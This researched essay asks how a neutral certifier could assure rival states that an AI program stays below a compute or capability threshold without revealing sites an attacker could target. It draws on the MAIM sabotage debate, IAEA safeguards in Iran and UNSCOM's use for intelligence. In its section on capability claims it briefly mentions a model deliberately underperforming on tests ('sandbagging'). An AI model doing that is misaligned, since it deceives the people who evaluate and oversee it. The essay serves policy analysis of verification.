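# Third-party certification of how far a state is from an AI threshold, without revealing what could be attacked

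## What the certificate would say and what it must hide

Third-party certification of an AI program is a proposed arrangement between rival states. A neutral person, organisation or technical system would examine confidential evidence about one state's AI work and pass a single agreed fact to the other state, for example that no training run has exceeded a certain size. This is meant to reassure a government that may consider sabotaging a rival's program because it believes the rival is close to a decisive AI capability. But the records that would reassure it, such as those showing where the chips are and how they connect, are much the same ones its planners would want for an attack. No two rival states have such an arrangement. They could draw on experience from arms control and on technical designs, most of which have not been built.

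The *prover* is the state or company whose program is being examined, and the *verifier* is the rival that wants reassurance and receives the certificate. The *certifier* sees the sensitive evidence and releases only the agreed statement. That statement is a *coarse claim*, which has only a few possible values, such as yes or no, or one of five bands. It refers to a *threshold*, an agreed level of computing power ("compute") or measured capability beyond which rivals would regard a program as dangerous. The certifier must hold back *targetable detail*, any information that would help an attacker, such as locations, network layouts, suppliers, key staff and security weaknesses.

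### Why a rival might consider sabotage

The best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) could overwhelm its rivals, and that a state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore threaten to disable a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, by covertly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by physically damaging its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat of striking before a rival's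 project succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that such threats are practical because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. It adds that security at most laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The main activity to deter would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and so might race ahead of every competitor.

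Both texts favour transparency, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention location checks and AI-assisted inspection of data centres as measures that could eventually supplement spying. But they want rival projects to remain vulnerable as well as visible, and they advise states not to harden their sites in ways that others might read as a drastic escalation. A certificate that withholds details useful for targeting would reassure the verifier but would not help it carry out a threat. Someone who accepts the whole of MAIM might object to certification for that reason.

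Critics of MAIM focus on how little states can see of their rivals' progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* describes the proposed red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate the difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would push states towards early or mistaken escalation in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Both sides treat ignorance of a rival's progress as dangerous, so the case for certification hardly depends on which side is right.

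Whether a state would attack is much less settled. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington accepted a risk of nuclear war, and they think preventive attack would become especially likely if a rival's systems were evidently improving themselves rapidly. Fearon (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, is more sceptical. AI would undo nuclear deterrence only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. Fearon expects neither, so states would have less reason to take extreme measures against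 a rival that pulls ahead.

Perceptions could matter more than the technical truth. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a state may act on a threat that later proves impossible, and that analysts' estimates of preventive conflict vary widely. They add that a real adversary would probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether its rival is on track to get one, and whether the rival would use it to destroy other states. This helps the case for certificates, because under that much doubt a modest increase in confidence may be enough to keep the adversary from war. A certificate addresses only whether the rival is on track, not what it intends to do.

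Iran or the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by August 2026, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published a list of 29 technology targets, including sites of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. An insurance executive told CNN that such buildings are in effect giant warehouses, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that about six months after drone strikes in March, Amazon's cloud division announced it could not restore data held only in one of its zones in the United Arab Emirates. Iran justified a July strike by citing Amazon's work for US military intelligence, so the episode is not a test of MAIM, but it does show how much damage an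 attacker with cheap drones can do once it knows where a data centre is.

### When a deal is possible

A certificate would be a form of arms control, which has historically been rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to what inspectors can learn beyond whether a state is complying. It finds the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But someone who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

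Their model has one state that monitors and one that might arm. In each period the monitoring state either makes a peaceful offer or takes a costly action, such as limited strikes or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Monitoring detects that investment with probability τ. Greater openness raises τ but may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict.

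A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, so that cheating does not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, N is what the arming state could expect from conflict once it has the new weapons, P is what it gets under punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ (less than 1) discounts the next period. On the left, S is the surplus that both states gain by avoiding arms and conflict. A state that cheats loses its share of S if the effort succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapons, or if the effort fails and monitoring detects it. The combined probability of these two events is λ + τ(1 − λ).

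A deal must also meet a security requirement, so that the monitoring state does not exploit what it has learned:

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what the monitoring state could expect from conflict after seeing everything that openness at level τ exposes. C is what the arming state expects if it shuts the inspectors out, tries to arm and fails. The left-hand side of the inequality adds up what the two sides could get by abandoning the deal, starting from a current period worth 1. The right-hand side is the total value of the disputed issues over all periods. As more militarily useful information leaks, W(τ) rises and the inequality eventually fails.

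Let L be the lowest τ that deters cheating and H the highest τ that is still safe for the arming state. When the verifier's own intelligence falls short of L, Coe and Vaynman show that a deal with monitoring exists if and only if

L ≤ H

In words, monitoring must be open enough to deter cheating before it becomes open enough to make an attack or a build-up attractive.

In the model, if openness had no effect on either side's prospects in a conflict, a deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. Leakage is therefore the only obstacle. A certifier who could pass on the fact of compliance and nothing else would remove it, and even an imperfect one would help by slowing the rise of W(τ). But the model has only two players, so it leaves out the possibility that the certifier lies, makes mistakes or works for somebody. It also assumes that a compliant state never looks guilty,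 which a real certifier could not guarantee.

As evidence, Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq's dealings with UN weapons inspectors, competition between the great powers in the interwar years, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they show how often it holds. In the interwar years, governments managed to limit capital ships, which they could count through espionage, but not land and air forces, where verification would have required inspectors on the ground.

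How severe the conflict is depends on what is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be more intrusive when the object is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, and more dangerous when the site holds other secrets. AI data centres are large, and satellites already detect many of them, but the activity inside is harder to check. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) write in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that "computations do not leave physical traces", so a visitor looking at a row of chips cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work.

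The location of chips is the clearest example of evidence that could help both a verifier and an attacker. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it would be very useful for a verifier to visit data centres and confirm that every chip is in its declared place. But armed forces that regard those chips as a crucial part of their power will not want a rival to know where all of them are, and knowing a data centre's address can also help someone carry out a cyberattack in peacetime. Businesses may mind much less. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that states keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspecting the facilities does not expose that equipment.

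### Compute claims and capability claims

A coarse claim about AI can refer to the compute that went into a system or to what the system can do.

Compute is the easier quantity to count. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse compare it to uranium in nuclear agreements, since chips are traceable and come from a highly concentrated supply chain. The evidence includes chip inventories, purchase records, power readings, network diagrams and job logs. Nearly all of it could help an attacker, because it shows where the machines are, who supplies them and which electrical and network links they depend on. A compute figure is also hard to interpret, because the link between training compute and performance is poorly understood. Harack and colleagues plan on the assumption that better algorithms may drastically raise what a given amount of compute can achieve, so a threshold that looked safe when two governments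 signed could be far too high three years later.

A capability claim, such as that no model in the program can do AI research unaided, directly addresses what the verifier fears. To support it, the certifier needs access to the model and a set of tests that the prover has not seen. The sensitive material changes to include a copy of the model that a rival could steal, ways to manipulate the model, the security of the servers that hold it, and the people who know how it works. The prover could also cheat by having the model underperform on purpose ("sandbagging") or by submitting a weaker one.

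Both claims are negative, and Harack and colleagues stress that negative claims are much harder to prove than positive ones. A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but to show that it lacks one, it has to account for every place the capability might be. Compute makes this somewhat easier because the stock of chips is finite, so the more chips a state can account for, the fewer remain for anything forbidden.

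### State A and the 10^27 claim

A worked example makes the demands concrete. State A wants to certify that no training run in its territory has passed 10^27 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total spent on a training run measures its size. Suppose, with invented round figures, that State A has 100,000 chips, that each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and that a training run achieves 40% of this maximum (the "utilisation"). Then:

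100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

So State A could cross the threshold only by using its whole stock for a single run for most of a year. The stock yields about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a full year. If State A can prove that at least 21% of that year's chip time went to other work, the remainder is too small for a forbidden run begun in the same year. The required share is sensitive to utilisation. At 60%, the run takes about 193 days, and State A has to account for 47% of its chip time. Undeclared hardware matters just as much, since about 79,000 hidden chips running at 40% for a year could reach the threshold on their own.

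To confirm the claim without taking State A's word for anything, an inspector would have to see a good deal:

| What the inspector must establish | Evidence | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips, and that no others exist | Purchase records, serial numbers, site visits, searches for undeclared sites | Locate the sites and cut off suppliers |
| The speed of each chip and how busy it was | Hardware specifications, utilisation logs, power and cooling data | Choose the substation or cooling plant to hit |
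| Which chips worked together on one run | Network layout and traffic records, including links between sites | Find the links to cut and the ways in for a cyberattack |
| What the chips computed | Program code, job logs, saved copies of models | Steal the model or exploit flaws in the software |
| That several smaller jobs were not stages of one run | The history of each saved model, interviews with engineers | Identify key staff |
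| That the records are genuine | Unannounced visits, checks for tampering | Learn guard routines and security weaknesses |

The network row covers more than one building because Harack and colleagues deliberately start from the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a large run over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. For the row on smaller jobs, the two governments must first agree on what counts as a single run. For example, if engineers train a model to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, save it, and resume two months later for another 6 × 10^26, the definition must establish whether that is one run or two.

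All this evidence supports a one-word answer, and several tools could produce that answer while exposing less of the evidence. A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string, usually a hash, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that anyone can check a later disclosure against it. State A could publish a commitment to its job logs every day and open the logs only to the certifier, who could tell immediately if anyone had rewritten them. A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. iPhones use one to protect fingerprint or face data. *Remote attestation* is a signed report from hardware that lets a distant party check which code the hardware is running. Together, an enclave and attestation could let an agreed program read State A's logs and release only a yes or a no.

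A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse judged in 2025 that such proofs still required too much computation for all but narrow uses in AI. An *information barrier*, which comes from warhead inspection, is equipment that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes or fails. Any such device may have a *side channel*, an unintended path by which information escapes, such as timing, sound, power draw or radio emissions.

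How strong the checks must be depends on the kind of cheater the designers expect. A *covert adversary* cheats only when it expects not to be caught, so a design can deter such a state with a good chance of detection rather than certainty. Coe and Vaynman's L can be below 1 for the same reason. But the cryptography and the sealed hardware protect and authenticate only evidence that State A has already declared. To rule out 79,000 chips in a building that appears in no inventory, the certifier still needs searches, supply-chain records or help from an intelligence service.

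## Nuclear safeguards: confidential declarations to an international inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest existing body to the certifier State A needs, and proposals for an international AI agency often copy it. States report their nuclear material to the agency in confidence. Its inspectors check the reports, and each year it publishes a short conclusion about each state. These checks are called *safeguards*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

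### From declaration to conclusion

A state must list all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect, according to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). It also supplies design information for every facility, including the layout, where material is kept and the routes it takes through the plant. For a new facility, the first details are due as soon as the government decides to build. Before it sends any inspectors, the IAEA therefore holds much of the information an attacker would want.

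Accounting comes next. Each facility consists of one or more "material balance areas", and the operator records everything that enters or leaves each area. The state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. From time to time the operator also measures everything that is physically there, and the agency compares the result with the books:

MUF = (B + I − D) − E

The "material unaccounted for" is MUF = B + I − D − E, where B is the measured stock at the start of the period, I and D are the recorded increases and decreases, and E is the measured stock at the end. In an invented example, a plant starts with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 250 kg and ships 240 kg, so it should have 410 kg according to its records. If the operator measures 409.5 kg, the MUF is 0.5 kg. Measurements are never exact, so a small difference doesn't prove that material is missing. Inspectors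 look for differences too large for measurement error to explain, and for small losses that could add up to enough for a weapon over the period.

The agency assumes that a cheating state would try to hide the violation. It might falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site until the inspectors had left. Seals and cameras make this harder. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what moved between visits. Together they provide what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors do not have to remeasure everything on each visit.

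During an inspection, inspectors examine records, take their own measurements, check the seals and may collect environmental samples. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. On routine visits they may enter only agreed "strategic points". Some operators also post operating data, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors then arrive at short notice to compare the plant with the figures already on file. The daily commitments that State A could make to its job logs would work much like this, except that a hash would not reveal the data to the inspectors.

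In Vienna, a team of analysts combines the declarations and inspection results with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments, which can include intelligence. An internal committee reviews the team's findings before the agency draws its conclusion. The inspected state receives a statement on each facility, usually within 60 days. Other governments see far less. The 35 states on the agency's Board of Governors receive an annual implementation report containing its conclusions.

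### Significant quantities and a coarse conclusion

The agency needs to know how much missing material would matter and how quickly it must detect the loss. Its unit is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. The time limits for detection depend on how long a state would take to turn the material into metal weapon components, assuming it already had the necessary plants and had tested the process. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

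| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
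| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear material, and it may relax them where it has. For planning how many items to check, the 2001 glossary defines a 90% chance of detection as high and 20% as low, and it usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The agency therefore designs its checks to deter a covert adversary.

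The inspectorate summarises its findings about a state in one of a few standard conclusions, though some states receive none. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, and for 2024 the inspectorate concluded that those items "remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The strongest conclusion, called the "broader conclusion", covers all nuclear material in a state, declared or not. To qualify, a state must have an Additional Protocol in force, which is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 2025, 75 states received the broader conclusion and the inspectorate was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

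The agency's conclusion is coarse in the sense used here, since it gives no weights, addresses or names. But it states only whether material has stayed in peaceful use, while State A wants to certify its distance from a threshold. A country with one small research reactor can receive the same conclusion as a country with tonnes of plutonium under seal. The agency has no standard conclusion about how close a state is to a bomb. When governments wanted to know that about Iran, the Board asked for separate, detailed reports with quantities and enrichment levels.

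### How the agency keeps secrets

The agency's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. The standard safeguards agreement goes further and bars the agency from passing on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except the Board and staff who need the information to do their jobs. If a state considers a design document especially sensitive, inspectors can read it on the state's premises and leave it there. The Additional Protocol also requires a formal confidentiality regime. Agency managers grade safeguards information by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.

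The Director General appoints inspectors and the Board approves them, but they can work in a country under its safeguards agreement only if its government accepts them. This lets a government refuse someone it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service without having to prove anything, but it also lets a government refuse inspectors because they are good at their jobs.

Under *managed access*, a provision of the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for special arrangements during inspections to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others to build nuclear weapons. It might cover some equipment or agree a fixed route through a building. The arrangements must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that the site hides no undeclared nuclear work. In a data centre, managed access could let inspectors count chips while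 keeping them away from guard posts and administrators' screens.

These rules protect the inside of a plant much better than its location. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran dated 4 June, was marked "For official use only" until the Board released it six days later. An annex lists the names and locations of all 22 of Iran's declared nuclear facilities, and the text identifies a tunnel complex at Isfahan as a store for uranium enriched up to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, criticized the report for giving much less detail on where the uranium is than Director General Rafael Grossi had given in media interviews.

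The Board is itself a weak point. Its members are governments, so a state's rivals may be among the first to read about it. Journalists may learn of a report soon afterwards. The Associated Press had seen a confidential report on Iran by the day the agency circulated it in November 2026.

### Iran, 2025–2026

Iran is the hardest test of this model, because two countries bombed facilities that were under safeguards. By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities. Inspectors knew much less about anything Iran had not declared. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and the rule on early notice of new facilities, and the agency lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich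 uranium.

On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution declaring Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing years of poor cooperation over undeclared material and activities. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Israel began attacking Iran the next day, and inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for that day to a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

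The resolution came one day before the strikes. It cannot have prompted them, because they must have taken far longer to prepare, but it may have affected their timing or given the attackers a justification. It was also easy to misread. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that neither the treaty nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance, and that the agency's governing bodies have never agreed on a definition. Being unable to rule out diversion is very different from finding it, but a government looking for grounds to attack has little reason to explain the difference.

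Iran was already accusing the agency before the bombing began. On the night of 11–12 June, an Iranian outlet published documents that Tehran said it had taken from Israel, and used them to accuse Grossi of cooperating with Israel. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) reported that the documents did not appear to contain concrete evidence. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that unnamed Iranian sources also alleged that Israel had secretly received Iran's classified correspondence with the agency. Israel Hayom and Ynet are both Israeli, so they are not neutral either.

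After the strikes, the charges became more specific. An adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament said that Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists and that inspectors had spied on facilities (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). Iran's consul general in India told journalists that IAEA staff had supplied addresses that enabled Israel to kill 16 scientists and researchers (Singh, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*, 2025). In September 2026, Iran said that earlier breaches of confidentiality at the IAEA had helped saboteurs, the state news agency reported (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026).

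These allegations all rest on the word of Iranian officials or on documents that Iran says it took from Israel. The claim about home addresses is the hardest to reconcile with how safeguards work, because material accounts and design files do not require them, though an inspector who visits a plant for years will learn who works there. Iran's suspicion is not far-fetched, since governments used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for intelligence in the 1990s, but that is not evidence about what happened in Iran.

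The agency has acknowledged one much smaller lapse. After inspecting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, inspectors took some pages of its design questionnaire to Vienna instead of leaving them at the agency's workplace on the site. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), this was an oversight that the agency regretted, and it returned the pages on 26 May. The agency concedes that the pages described part of the plant's interior but denies that they contained anything that compromised its security. American aircraft bombed Fordow less than four weeks after the agency returned the pages.

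Iran called the inspectors' conduct a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors involved. The agency replied that the withdrawal was unjustified because there had been no breach of confidentiality. Nothing on the public record connects the pages to the strike. But part of a plant's description was outside the country for 12 days, and only Iran and the agency could judge how much that mattered.

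The agency answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but offered to discuss new procedures that took account of Iran's security concerns. On 13 June, Grossi reminded the Board that earlier resolutions by the agency's members treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law, though the agency had no power to enforce those resolutions.

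For a while, access seemed to be returning. Inspectors went back to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, which demanded full compliance. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* records that China, Niger and Russia voted against it. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. According to Newsday, Iran had still let inspectors into every undamaged facility except an unfinished power plant at least once by late February, but it had not let them into any of the bombed ones.

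A similar sequence followed in 2026. In early February the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked to inspect the tunnels. Its next report on Iran is dated 27 February, and Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* singled out Isfahan in its headline as a place of interest. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and the agency again stopped its inspections. As in June, one day is too short for the report to have caused the attack. But a state that has twice been bombed within a day of an unfavourable document from its certifier will not care much whether the document caused the attack.

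Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead after Washington and Tehran reached an outline agreement in June 2026, but they resumed only at Bushehr. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that in November Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and insisted that the agency keep its work confidential. Such a reward could tempt any inspector or clerk with access to the files to sell information, even if the rules forbid it.

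At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). The order of events supports Iran on how the gap in inspections began. But the four governments have a point about why it has lasted, because Iran has shown at Bushehr that it can arrange a visit when it wants one.

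On 7 December 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency had no inspectors in the country (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). The agency is supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it has been unable to check Iran's for a year and a half and cannot tell how much there is or where it is. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the same four powers, notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify. The attackers damaged or destroyed the enrichment plants they knew about, but as a result of the attacks they knew less about the uranium than before.

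### What State A could take from safeguards

State A could adopt several of these methods almost unchanged. It could post daily figures to a mailbox, let inspectors read its network diagrams only on its own premises, reject particular inspectors, and use managed access inside its data centres. These methods could keep design detail from its rivals, as they mostly have under nuclear safeguards.

It could also calculate how often inspectors need to visit. The agency bases its detection goals on how long a cheating state would need, and the same approach works for compute. With 100,000 chips, State A would need about 290 days to complete a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP, so a check every six months would catch one in progress. With a million chips of the same kind, the run would take 29 days, and inspectors would need to check about as often as they are supposed to check highly enriched uranium.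 If the threshold stays fixed while the chip stock grows, inspections must become more frequent.

Gaps in inspectors' access would do more lasting harm to AI verification than to nuclear safeguards. If inspectors return to Isfahan and find the uranium, they can weigh it and compare the result with the last verified figure. Past computations leave no material to measure, so inspectors returning to a data centre would have to rely on logs that State A had committed to in their absence. If an attack or a political dispute had interrupted the logging, the missing logs could not be replaced.

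The greatest difficulty is keeping locations secret. An inspectorate knows every declared site because its staff have to go there, and the IAEA also names the sites in reports to its Board. State A could negotiate a stricter rule, under which the certifier reports only whether a run has passed the threshold and never publishes a list of data centres. Rival governments would then not receive the addresses from the certifier, but the addresses would still be in its files and its inspectors' memories. Withholding an address from the inspectorate prevents verification, as at the new Isfahan enrichment plant, whose exact location the IAEA does not know. Iran says attackers struck that plant anyway.

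State A would also have to plan for the possibility that the certifier cannot clear it. Inspectorates often lack the evidence to clear a state for reasons unrelated to cheating. For 2025, the IAEA found no cause for concern in Ukraine but could not give it the broader conclusion, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. Iran received an adverse finding one day before Israel attacked it. An agreement for State A would therefore need separate answers for "the threshold has been passed" and "we could not check". It would also need a fixed period in which State A could supply missing evidence before the verifier learned of either answer.

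## UN weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991–1998, and their use for intelligence

Iran's charges against the IAEA remain unproven, but American officials confirmed that the United States had collected intelligence through a UN inspection body in Iraq. That body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), worked there from 1991 to 1998, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. The Security Council told it to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear work. The Council made lifting economic sanctions conditional on Iraq's compliance.

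### Borrowed staff and equipment

The original plan was for Iraq to declare its weapons and for UNSCOM to check the declaration. By the summer of 1991 Iraq was plainly hiding things, so the inspectors needed intelligence to find them. UNSCOM recruited Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, to organise the information that governments sent in. Ritter (1998), in *Yale-UN Oral History*, gives an unusually frank account of how the commission worked, though he had resigned in protest two months before giving it.

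UNSCOM used more than 7,000 inspectors over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). Governments lent many of them. Global Policy Forum notes that UNSCOM might ask a country for three linguists and had no way to check who they were. Ritter says that Americans and Britons got most of the important posts because they were the best qualified, and that other nationalities got the lesser ones. Ritter was a UN employee until early 1994, but from July 1995 the Pentagon paid his salary while he ran some of UNSCOM's most sensitive work.

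UNSCOM also had no high-altitude aircraft of its own. It chose the sites in Iraq to photograph, and the US Air Force flew U-2 spy planes over them from Saudi Arabia at American expense. The United States therefore knew which sites UNSCOM suspected. The film went first to Washington, where analysts studied it before sending prints and notes to UNSCOM in New York.

The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway in Bahrain, where inspection teams assembled. Its staff gave the teams secret briefings before they left for Iraq. When the teams came back, Gateway helped debrief them and passed what they had learned to the four governments, whose analysts then reported to UNSCOM. The IAEA's rules forbid it to give such information to individual states, but UNSCOM did so routinely.

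Ritter says that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors told their governments about Gateway, and that those governments told Iraq. Vest and Madsen (1999) write that France and Russia, which had business interests in Iraq, used inspectors as spies for their own purposes.

By 1995 the American analysis no longer satisfied UNSCOM, because it focused on fixed sites while Iraq was moving equipment in trucks. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the commission, agreed to take U-2 film to Israel, whose analysts had experience hunting mobile targets. He had been wary of working closely with Israel, and according to Ritter he warned, "If this gets out, we're dead."

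### Eavesdropping and its disclosure

The best-documented case of spying began as an UNSCOM project. The Iraqi forces that hid weapons from inspectors also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1996 Ekéus approved missions in which inspectors secretly carried radio scanners, in their backpacks according to Time. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. The messages included warnings that inspectors were coming, but the translations arrived too late to help during the inspections.

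UNSCOM decided that carrying scanners was too dangerous for its inspectors. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that relayed the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA). Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the United States let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, and his American deputy. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government. UNSCOM could not confirm this, and at one point its staff were so suspicious that American officials arranged for them to inspect raw material at NSA headquarters.

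Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused Washington of undercutting UNSCOM by withholding intelligence. The eavesdropping became public on 6 January 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported it. The Arms Control Association traced the reports to sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described an operation to penetrate Iraqi intelligence and track Saddam's movements. The Post had known about the intercepts for months but had agreed to hold back the details after officials said publishing them would harm national security.

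RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler's answer: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials at first conceded only that they had received some intelligence as a by-product of inspections, and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. A day later they confirmed the radio intercepts and called the extra information a bonus that did not depart from UNSCOM's mandate. That defence is partly convincing for the scanners, since nobody could listen to the men hiding weapons without also hearing Saddam's guards, but it does not explain why Washington kept control of the intercepts.

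It also does not cover a second operation, which the Post disclosed in March 1999. UNSCOM watched distant sites with video cameras and had adopted a new system for sending back the pictures. The American technicians who installed and maintained the system worked for US intelligence, and they rigged UNSCOM's equipment, without its permission, to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, according to CBS News. A certifier that let another government's technicians install monitoring equipment in State A's data centres would run the same risk.

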